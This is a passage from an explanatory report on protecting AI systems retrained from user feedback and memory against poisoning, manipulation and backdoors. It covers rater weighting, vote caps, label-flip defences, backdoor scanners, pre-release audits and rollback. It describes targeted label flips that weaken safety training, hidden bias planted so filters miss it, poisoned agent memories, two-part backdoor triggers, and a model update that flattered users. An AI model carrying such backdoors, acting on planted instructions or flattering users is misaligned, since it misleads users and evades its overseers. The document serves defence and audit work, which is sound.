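The company can also show the same pair of replies to several reviewers and see whether they agree. Reviewers may disagree without anyone being wrong, since one person may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests distinguishing errors from differences in preference by checking whether each reviewer is consistent. The company would ask the same question again on another day, change the wording, or swap the order of the replies. Reviewers who contradict themselves are adding noise, while reviewers who consistently differ from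 one another probably have different preferences.

The company can use the scores from these checks to set a reviewer's weight in training, but averaging them can hide a problem. Suppose a reviewer scores 0.9 for consistency over time, 0.9 for consistency across wordings and 0.3 for consistency when the order changes, because they nearly always pick the reply on the left. The average is 0.7, which looks acceptable, but the lowest score, 0.3, gives a better idea of how reliable their votes are.

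The company should store corrections separately from clicks. A customer who writes "the fee ended after month 12" has made a claim that an employee can check against the contract, so one good correction can justify a change regardless of the vote count. A click contains no claim to check, so it takes many clicks to justify a change. Separate storage lets the company tightly limit the influence of clicks without ignoring a single customer who has spotted a real mistake.

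### How much weight each rater gets

A developer can estimate raters' reliability without knowing the right answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates the true preferences and each rater's reliability together. In methods of this kind, a program first guesses the right answers, perhaps by majority vote. It then scores each rater by how often they match those answers, gives higher-scoring raters more weight, works out the answers again, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

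One common formula gives a rater who is right with probability r a weight of ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. A single 90% rater can therefore outvote five 60% raters.

Judging raters by how often they agree with one another works well when mistakes are scattered, but badly when liars co-operate. If 200 false accounts vote the same way on a topic and 50 customers vote the other way, the program will probably rate the false accounts as reliable and the customers as unreliable. It could avoid this by scoring raters on questions with known answers, or on other topics where the false accounts are in a minority.

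*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight, w, to each comparison instead of each rater. If the model currently puts the probability that the reported order is right at p, the method uses

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

If p is 0.8, a weight of 1 leaves the probability at 0.8. A weight of 0.5 makes it 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the comparison has no effect on training. A weight of 0 makes it 0.2, which reverses the comparison. Reversal can make mislabelled data useful, but an attacker who made genuine votes look unreliable could in principle cause the system to learn the opposite of those votes.

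Medians offer some protection against exaggeration. If five raters score how much they value long answers as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the mean is 3.2 and the median is 3. If the last rater claims 100, the mean jumps to 22.4 and the median stays at 3. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to reward models. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a rater can't get a better result by claiming the opposite of what they want. The overall guarantee is approximate because the program has to estimate each rater's preferences from limited data. A median gives no protection once false accounts outnumber genuine ones.

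### Caps per person and per topic

Suppose customers cast 100,000 genuine votes in a week, and a reseller controls 200 false accounts that cast five votes each. The 1,000 false votes are about 1% of the total. But the reseller cares about only one router, and casts all the false votes on replies about it. If customers cast just 50 genuine votes on those replies, about 95% of the votes on the topic are false.

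A limit of five votes per account changes nothing, because no false account exceeds it. Bursztein suggests either capping each user's contributions or giving each additional contribution less weight. If a user's first vote counts as 1 and each later vote counts half as much as the one before, their total stays below 2 however often they vote. The table shows how different rules affect the router topic if each genuine vote comes from a different, long-standing customer.

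| Rule | Weight of false votes | Weight of genuine votes | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or five votes per account | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Each further vote counts half as much | 387.5 | 50 | 89% |
| One vote per account on each topic | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| New accounts together get at most 20% of a topic | 12.5 | 50 | 20% |

Limits on individuals aren't enough here, because the reseller has four times as many accounts as there are genuine voters on the router. Only the last rule stops the false accounts from winning. The company therefore needs caps for each topic as well as for each person. It could also turn off automatic updates for any topic with too few established voters and have an employee read the replies instead.

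Topic caps don't work well if the company defines topics too broadly, because the attack's 50 votes on the router are again hidden among thousands about routers in general. If it defines them too narrowly, hardly any topic has enough votes to learn from. A cap on new accounts will delay honest complaints about a product that only new customers have.

The Chatbot Arena simulations give some evidence that topics with little feedback are the easiest to influence. Raising a model with 2,443 genuine votes from 129th place to 125th took 381 votes, while raising one with 47,703 genuine votes from fifth to first took 3,127. The number of votes needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models' scores, so the number of genuine votes may not explain the whole difference.

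With an ordinary average, each voter has more influence over an item that few people vote on. One vote is 2% of the result when 50 people vote, and 0.02% when 5,000 do. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) designed a voting rule that removes this advantage. They proved that no voter can change any item's score by more than a small amount that the operator sets, a property they call Lipschitz resilience.

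*Solidago* (2022) describes how a video recommendation platform, Tournesol, uses the same property. Its operators set a limit, L, on how far one contributor can move a score, and each contributor has a voting weight of at most 1. If k contributors with full weight all push the same way, the highest score they can produce is

100 × kL ÷ √(1 + (kL)²)

With the limit L set at 0.1, two contributors can raise a video's score to at most 19.6, just below the 20 it needs for Tournesol to recommend it, and three can raise it to 28.7. The designers worried that a limit of 0.05 would leave only very popular videos with meaningful scores, while at 0.2 three people could raise a video's score above 40.

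But the same formula gives 200 contributors a maximum of 99.9. A limit on each voter protects a score from a few people and does little against someone with hundreds of accounts, unless the operator also gives doubtful accounts less weight.

### Correcting for random mistakes

Some wrong comparisons will remain after all these checks, so researchers have changed the training itself to cope with them. Much of this work concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty called the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the observed order. The loss is therefore large when the model gives the opposite order a high probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss.

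Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, supposed that chance reverses each comparison with the same probability, e, which is below one half. They replaced the usual loss with this one:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(observed order) − e × loss(reversed order)] ÷ (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss the program would have calculated from clean data. To see why, let A be the loss for the true order and B the loss for its reverse. There are two possible cases:

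- With probability 1 − e, the observed order is the true one, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)A − eB] ÷ (1 − 2e).
- With probability e, the observed order is reversed, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)B − eA] ÷ (1 − 2e).

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them gives

[(1 − e)²A − e(1 − e)B + e(1 − e)B − e²A] ÷ (1 − 2e)

The B terms cancel, leaving A × [(1 − e)² − e²] ÷ (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the answer is A.

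For example, suppose the flip rate e is 0.2 and the model gives the true order a probability of 0.8. The clean loss is 0.223. The flipped comparisons raise the average ordinary loss to 0.500. The corrected loss is −0.239 when the observed order is true and 2.072 when it is reversed, so its average is 0.223, equal to the clean loss.

The correction slows learning. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If 30% of comparisons are wrong, a developer needs about six times as much data to get the same guarantee. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the data contain no information about the true order. The theory also assumes that the developer knows e, but in practice developers try several values and keep the one that works best.

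### When an attacker chooses the flips

The proof assumes that every comparison has the same chance of being wrong. An attacker can leave most comparisons alone and reverse only those that serve the attack. In the router example, false votes are 1% of the total, so the company might set e at 0.01, which barely changes the loss. But 95% of the votes on the router topic are false, and no value of e below one half can correct for that.

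*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed how precise such an attack can be. The researchers ranked about 102,000 comparisons by how strongly each one trained a reward model to prefer safe answers, then reversed a small share of the highest-ranked ones. A new reward model trained on the altered data scored much lower on safety but almost the same on ordinary chat.

The correction can even help the attacker. The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus [e ÷ (1 − 2e)] × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The extra term rewards the model for being more confident in whatever order the data contain. This compensates for random flips, which make a model too hesitant, but when an attacker has chosen the flips, it pushes the model harder towards the attacker's answers.

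In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed a defence that works whichever comparisons an attacker reverses, up to a fixed number, K. The more the two replies in a comparison differ, the more reversing it can affect training. The defence therefore scores each comparison by this difference and removes the K highest-scoring ones. A gentler version keeps them all but gives the highest-scoring ones less weight. The attacker can't change a score by reversing a comparison, because the difference is the same size in either order.

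The method doesn't try to find the reversed comparisons. Instead, it limits the harm they can do. With N comparisons in total, the attack can shift the average training step by at most

K × (highest remaining score) ÷ (N − K)

Throwing away good data adds further error. The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips, and it assumes that the attacker only reverses comparisons and doesn't write new replies. It also applies only to a simple kind of model, in which training adjusts one set of weights on top of fixed numerical descriptions of the text, and it assumes that those weights stay within a limited distance of their starting point.

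Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and reversed 30% of them, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how much each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. "Regularisation" is a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target |
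|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Loss corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The 2024 correction was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where it did far more harm than having no defence. Trimming alone also failed against the targeted attack, because it removed only 42% of the reversed comparisons and discarded a lot of good data. Adding regularisation to trimming helped considerably, but most of the improvement came from the regularisation. WDPO, an existing method for data whose population changes, did slightly better than the two combined.

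The defence can also do more harm than the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, trimming with regularisation beat ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% or 30% of comparisons. When the attacker reversed 5%, it left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. A company that expects its other checks to stop most false votes might therefore be better off without it. The distances are also averages over thousands of prompts, so the model could reverse completely on one router even when the average distance is small.

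### Hostile feedback during live learning

Some systems ask for new comparisons as they learn instead of using a fixed dataset. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies this kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their program compares each course of action with a standard one m times and uses the share of wins as the basis for a reward. They assume the attacker can reverse at most C of the m answers and the defender knows C.

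The defence raises each share of wins, s, to

s + [C ÷ (C + m)] × (1 − s)

With 100 comparisons and up to 25 hostile ones, a share of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and a share of 0.9 becomes 0.92. Low shares rise most, so the program keeps trying options that an attacker may have made look worse. But the adjustment never changes the order of the options, so much of the protection must come from asking far more questions than the attacker can corrupt, and the proof requires m to grow in proportion to C.

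The researchers tested the defense with a simulated agent on an 11-by-11 grid. Under attack, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, almost exactly as often as an ordinary agent that nobody attacked. This is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems, because an ordinary agent would probably have withstood the same attack. With the settings the researchers list, their formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each action, and the attacker could reverse fewer than one in a million of them.

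Both defences need a believable limit on the number of hostile changes, and neither can provide one. The broadband company would have to get it from account checks and caps, because without a cap K and C are guesses. If new accounts can supply no more than 20% of the weight on a topic, and established accounts are mostly honest, then 20% is a reasonable limit for that topic.

### Writing to an agent's memory

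One memory entry can do as much damage as hundreds of votes, because the assistant may read it before every relevant answer. A stored rule that the old plan has no fee keeps its full influence, whereas a single example used in retraining is usually diluted among thousands of others. Developers can limit the influence of memory entries by recording where each one came from, deleting old ones and controlling whose conversations each one can affect.

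A source label records whether an entry came from a customer, an employee, a web page or the assistant's own reasoning. The company's software can then refuse to store standing instructions from web pages. But the label has to record where the text originally came from. In the attacks Microsoft found, users unknowingly sent the hidden instructions, so a simple label would have listed the users as the source.

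When GitHub's Copilot stores a fact about a project in memory, it cites the lines of code that support the fact, and it checks those lines again before relying on it. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. In every test case, the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. These cases were fairly easy, because the agents could check the code and the citations were plainly bad. A false memory that cites real but misleading code would be a harder test. Many things a customer-service assistant remembers, such as a caller's preferences, also have no equivalent of the code to check against.

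Expiry limits how long a bad entry can last. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, the system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the 28-day period may restart each time Copilot validates and uses the entry. This removes forgotten entries, but it wouldn't remove a false one that Copilot kept accepting, and those do the most harm. For facts such as prices, the broadband company could set a fixed expiry date that use doesn't extend, so that someone has to confirm the entry again.

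Copilot also restricts who an entry can affect. A user's stored preferences apply only in that user's later sessions, and facts about a project stay within that project. *GitHub Copilot's agentic memory system*, jennypng's personal notes on the design, adds that only contributors with permission can create project memories. These rules stop a stranger from planting a fact, but one careless or dishonest contributor could still mislead everyone else on the project. Administrators can review project facts and delete them for everyone, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Asking the agent to forget a fact only marks it down and doesn't delete it.

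Deleting an entry helps only after somebody has noticed that it is wrong. The company could require approval before an entry that affects other people takes effect. A customer's wish for short answers could take effect at once, because a mistake would affect only that customer. A note that the customer has a fee waiver should wait for a check against the billing system, and a rule about everyone's fees should wait for approval from someone in the billing department. If the assistant proposes 3,000 entries a week and only 60 would affect other customers, one employee could read all 60 in an afternoon.

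## The case for auditing every retrained model before release

The broadband company's customers deal with the finished model and never see its training data. Supporters of retraining audits point out that the model can behave badly even when every conversation, vote and memory entry that shaped it deserved approval.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how this can happen without an attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Inspecting individual clicks could not have revealed that fault.

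An attacker can get a similar result on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short answers to general questions while favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining answers were ones like a three-word definition of a software interface. After training on such answers, GPT-4.1 named the UK in about half of its replies to questions about its favourite things. Filtering the data with a language model given an exact description of the attack didn't lower that rate, and having another model reword every answer lowered it only to 44%.

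In the main experiments, the biased model produced every training example, and the attack's strength depended on the share of examples it produced. A firm that sells the broadband company a complete set of example answers could carry out this attack, but an outsider who can add only a few conversations a week probably couldn't.

An audit also covers faults that don't come from the data, such as a bug in the code that calculates rewards or the edits to a handful of neurons that Microsoft demonstrated.

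### Freezing the candidate and repeating its training

To start the audit, the company stores the new checkpoint where nobody can change it and records its hash. It does the same for the dataset version, the starting checkpoint, the reward code, the training settings and the standing instructions the assistant reads before each conversation. Otherwise, engineers could release a different model from the one testers approved.

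Auditors then check that the declared data and settings produced the candidate. The most direct check is to use them to train again from the same starting checkpoint and compare the results. These may not match exactly even if the declaration is true, because processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Auditors can repeat the declared training several times to learn how much variation is normal, then check whether the candidate differs by more than that.

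Repeating only part of the training run takes less compute. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint after each hundredth of the run, and the auditors repeat five of the 100 segments, chosen at random. If someone used undeclared data in 20 segments, the auditors have a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one segment was affected, the chance is 5%. The auditors should also always repeat the last segment, because its result would differ from the candidate if someone had edited the model after training.

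A match shows that the records are complete, but not that the recorded data are trustworthy, so the remaining steps examine the model's behaviour.

### Comparing the candidate with the previous version

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same overall score but fail on different questions. Suppose the old version answers 1,900 of 2,000 test questions correctly and the candidate answers 1,898. The candidate might have corrected 25 of the old version's errors and made 27 new ones. Auditors should read those 27. If 20 of them concern one router, and no answers about that router improved, chance is a poor explanation. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all 20 would be for the worse only about once in a million tries. The company should choose which groups of questions to compare before it sees the results, because anyone who searches the results for patterns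 will find some by luck.

Auditors can also compare the two versions on questions without known answers, by measuring how far the probabilities have moved. One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = sum, over possible answers, of new × ln(new ÷ old)

Here "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the two versions give to each answer. Suppose the old version answers that there is a £60 fee with probability 0.95 and that there is no fee with probability 0.05, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. The difference is then 0.32, compared with zero for two identical versions. The candidate still gives the right answer seven times in ten, so a test that asks once could easily miss the change. The company can run this comparison on 100,000 recent questions and have people read the few hundred with the largest differences.

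Many large differences will be intentional, because the company retrained the assistant to change it. The fixed questions also become less useful if engineers keep adjusting the training until the candidate passes them. Keeping some questions secret from the training team and replacing them regularly reduces this problem.

### Questioning by people and by other models

Fixed tests cover only behaviours that somebody thought to test. OpenAI therefore also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". They look for problems that automatic tests and user trials might miss, and their judgement depends partly on taste.

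Automated auditors can hold far more conversations than people can. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model to test another. A person writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the assistant steers elderly callers towards one reseller". The auditing model then invents a caller and a situation, writes the caller's side of the conversation, and can make up the results if the assistant tries to consult a billing system. If one approach leads nowhere, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A separate model scores each conversation for signs of bad behaviour, so people need to read only the worst ones.

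In a pre-fill audit, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model finishes it. Draganov and colleagues used openings such as "My loyalty is to", which can draw out a preference that the model wouldn't express unprompted. This requires control over how the answer starts, which the researchers had only for models with public weights. They also asked models directly about their favourite things. These questions exposed the simple form of the attack but worked much less well when the researchers hid the attack behind a trigger.

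### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose a candidate gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 answers, at random. Each answer has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, that figure must fall to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A handy approximation is to divide three by the rate. The number of prompts grows quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer.

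| How often the behaviour occurs | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Prompts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The broadband company's release test of 2,000 old questions would miss a one-in-1,000 fault about 14% of the time. Passing 3,000 prompts without a failure wouldn't prove the model safe either, because a slightly rarer fault could still go undetected. Intercom's Fin resolves 2 million queries a week, so a one-in-1,000 fault there would mean 2,000 bad answers a week.

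These figures assume that the audit catches every harmful answer. If the model that scores the answers detects only half of the harmful ones, the audit needs 5,990 prompts instead of 2,995. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, reviewers must sort through about 60 false alarms to find three real cases.

The audit's prompts must also cover the topics on which the model may misbehave. Suppose questions about one router make up one in 1,000 conversations, and the candidate model recommends a dishonest reseller in a tenth of its answers to them. An auditor who samples ordinary conversations needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a recommendation, while one who asks only about that router needs 29. Even 30,000 prompts might never reveal the problem if they only reword questions about other routers.

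Test prompts cannot expose a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger, even if an auditor runs a billion. Attackers can also require two triggers at once. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes an attack that places one phrase in the system's standing instructions and another in the user's message, and trains the model to ignore either phrase alone. With 1,000 candidate phrases for each position, an auditor would have to try a million pairs.

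### Scanning for backdoors without knowing the trigger

A backdoor scanner looks for the trigger inside the model instead of hoping that a tester will type it. The technical paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, sets out four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write. It repeats this with 510 different settings, to draw out as many memorised examples as possible.
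2. It groups the resulting texts and picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It cuts the fragments into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, with weights that the scanner's designers chose. The scanner measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the question, because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately. It measures how random the output is, since a trigger that forces one fixed reply removes most of the randomness. It also measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger should produce low values on all three.

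In the fourth step, the scanner tests for a fixed-reply backdoor by checking whether a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to different questions much more alike. For a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of the trigger did so about half the time. But they warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

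The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft still advises using it as one part of a wider defence. It can't find a trigger that the model never leaks, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor, including those that developers add to identify their own models.

Other scanners search through possible text to reconstruct a likely trigger and the reply it produces. In the scoring method described in the TrojAI report, the scanner inserts the reconstructed trigger into ordinary prompts and counts how often the model gives the reconstructed reply. If that happens on 90 of 100 prompts, the model scores 0.9 and deserves a much closer look.

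A newer approach compares the suspect model with a trusted one and needs no guess about the trigger at all. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, took a trusted model and trained it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the backdoor, because the trigger is absent from those prompts. They then gave both models a wide range of new prompts and added up the differences in activity across the layers of the network:

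score = sum, over layers, of the distance between the two models' activity

Large scores point to prompts that trigger something the copy never learned. In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Using a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, they found that prompts with that tone scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while related prompts that didn't trigger the backdoor scored nearly 4 above. An auditor who saw several Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list would know to investigate that topic. But the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, and a real auditor wouldn't know which ones to add.

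The broadband company could use its previous release as the trusted model. This would help it check what the latest training had added, but any backdoor already in the previous release would also be in the copy. The method could also complement Microsoft's, because Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training data in a backdoored model of their own.

### Tracing a behaviour to data or rewards

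Once auditors have found a suspect answer, they need to know what caused it. The most useful tools for this rely on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that shows how the loss on a piece of text would change if that weight rose slightly. A training step on one example moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, which may also make the suspect answer more or less likely. The effect is approximately

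change in loss on the suspect answer = −(step size) × (example's gradient · answer's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights and a step size of 0.01, and the suspect answer's gradient is (2, −1). A training example with the gradient (1.5, −0.5) gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so training on it lowered the loss on the suspect answer by about 0.035 and made the answer more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 0.5) gives −2.5, so training on it made the answer less likely. TracIn, a method Google researchers published in 2020, adds up these effects over several saved checkpoints. Influence functions, a related family of methods, estimate how the finished model would differ if it had been trained without a particular example.

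A large language model has billions of weights, so calculating these lists for every example takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore compress the gradients or examine only a shortlist of examples. The results are estimates, so the auditors should test them by retraining the model without the suspect examples and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

A list of the most influential examples could be useless against an attack like Phantom Transfer, in which thousands of harmless-looking answers each contribute a little. If 20,000 answers from one supplier each lower the loss by 0.0001, none of them will reach the top of the list, even though their scores add up to 2. The company should therefore read the highest-scoring examples and also add up the scores by supplier, account and date. It can calculate these totals only if it has kept provenance records.

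Auditors have to search differently when a model was trained by reinforcement learning, because the model wrote the answers itself. They can compare rewards in the training logs. If replies that wrongly waived the cancellation fee earned an average of 0.9 and correct replies earned 0.6, the reward is the likely cause, and deleting conversations won't fix it. Auditors also have to look for what is missing from the logs. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because Cursor's software discarded the sessions that contained them.

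### Limited release, approval and rollback

A candidate that passes these checks goes to a small share of users first. This catches common problems in real conditions, but it adds little protection against rare ones unless the company has many users. If the broadband company handles 5,000 conversations a week and sends 5% of them to the candidate, the candidate will handle 250. A fault that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations has a 22% chance of appearing at least once that week.

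Users may also like the fault. The April update did well in OpenAI's user trial and on most of its fixed tests, but none of those tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the same kind of click had helped to train the model.

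OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the trial results look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. The outcome then depends more on the judgment of the person who decides, so the approval record should name that person, give the hash of the exact checkpoint they approved, and keep any objections they overruled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for the most dangerous capabilities among an internal advisory group that recommends safeguards, company leaders who accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee that oversees the decisions.

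Rollback is the last part of the audit, and the company has to prepare it before the release. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On a five-hour update cycle, a rollback that long would overlap with nearly five scheduled releases.

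The broadband company would need to take these steps in roughly this order:

1. Stop scheduled training, so that no new checkpoint starts from the faulty one.
2. Change the assistant's instructions or switch off the affected feature, if that limits the harm at once.
3. Restore the earlier checkpoint along with the instructions, settings and document collection that the company tested it with.
4. Remove or quarantine memory entries that the faulty version wrote.
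5. Quarantine its conversations and the feedback on them, so that they don't enter the next training set.
6. Run the fixed tests again on the restored system.

Rehearsing a rollback matters because the old model may no longer work with the systems around it. The billing system may have changed since the old model was replaced, or the new model may have stored memories in a format that the old one can't read.

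### Change plans agreed with regulators

Medical device regulators have long faced a similar problem. A manufacturer normally needs permission to change a device significantly, and software that learns could need it repeatedly. In December 2022 the US Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

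A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for each change, covering data collection, retraining, testing and release. Then it assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another, which OpenAI's separate tests failed to show in April 2025. A company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a protected test set. If an update falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use.

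The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, and to take appropriate measures against data poisoning.

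These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An assistant that only answers questions about broadband would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers can have credit probably would.

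Separate rules in the Act have applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under those rules and California's law on frontier AI. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models that only its own staff use.

Under an agreed plan, the developer chooses its tests before it knows the results, when it has less reason to lower the standard. But if a poisoned update passes those tests, it goes to patients or customers, because the regulator has already given permission.

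### OpenAI's staged reviews

Some developers now review a model several times before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the life of the company's models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

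During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. The model has no internet connection, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a research model is much simpler than replacing one the public depends on, which helps explain why the 2025 rollback took much longer, at 24 hours.

Before OpenAI employees can use the model for ordinary work, it has to pass tests of how it behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would have acted. Internal use gives the model access to the company's source code and messages, so OpenAI continues to monitor all internal use.

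Public release brings more safety tests and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations. Reviewers also recheck the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. An internal safety group may examine decisions at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

The middle stage has already proved useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

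OpenAI also wants some of the review to happen earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. The company calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI models are harder to analyse with the same rigour.

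These reviews deal mainly with models that misbehave or that people misuse, and poisoned data is only one cause of misbehaviour. They also leave most of the judgement to the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI began to address this in November 2026 by inviting four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

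## The case for frequent updates corrected from live use

While auditors examine a candidate model, customers keep using the old one, with whatever faults it has. Supporters of frequent updates think developers underestimate this harm because nobody has to approve leaving a faulty model running.

Suppose the broadband company cuts its cancellation fee, about 100 customers a week ask about the fee, and the assistant learns prices only through retraining. With weekly retraining, the assistant would quote the old fee for three and a half days on average, to about 50 customers, ignoring the time that training takes. Retraining every five hours would reduce that to one or two customers. The company could instead fix a price at once by editing a document the assistant reads, so the case for fast retraining is stronger for habits that no document can correct, such as misjudging what a customer wants.

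*When to Retrain* (2026) notes that even after a team decides to replace a model, the old one keeps making predictions on changed data until the new one is live. Many production systems retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence on when a more sophisticated policy does better.

Delay does the most harm where opponents change their behaviour on purpose, so fast retraining is itself a defence for a malware detector or a fraud model. In 2019 Pendlebury and colleagues tested Android malware detectors on apps from the two years after the training data, and the detectors got much worse as the apps got newer. Earlier tests had hidden this decline by mixing old and new apps.

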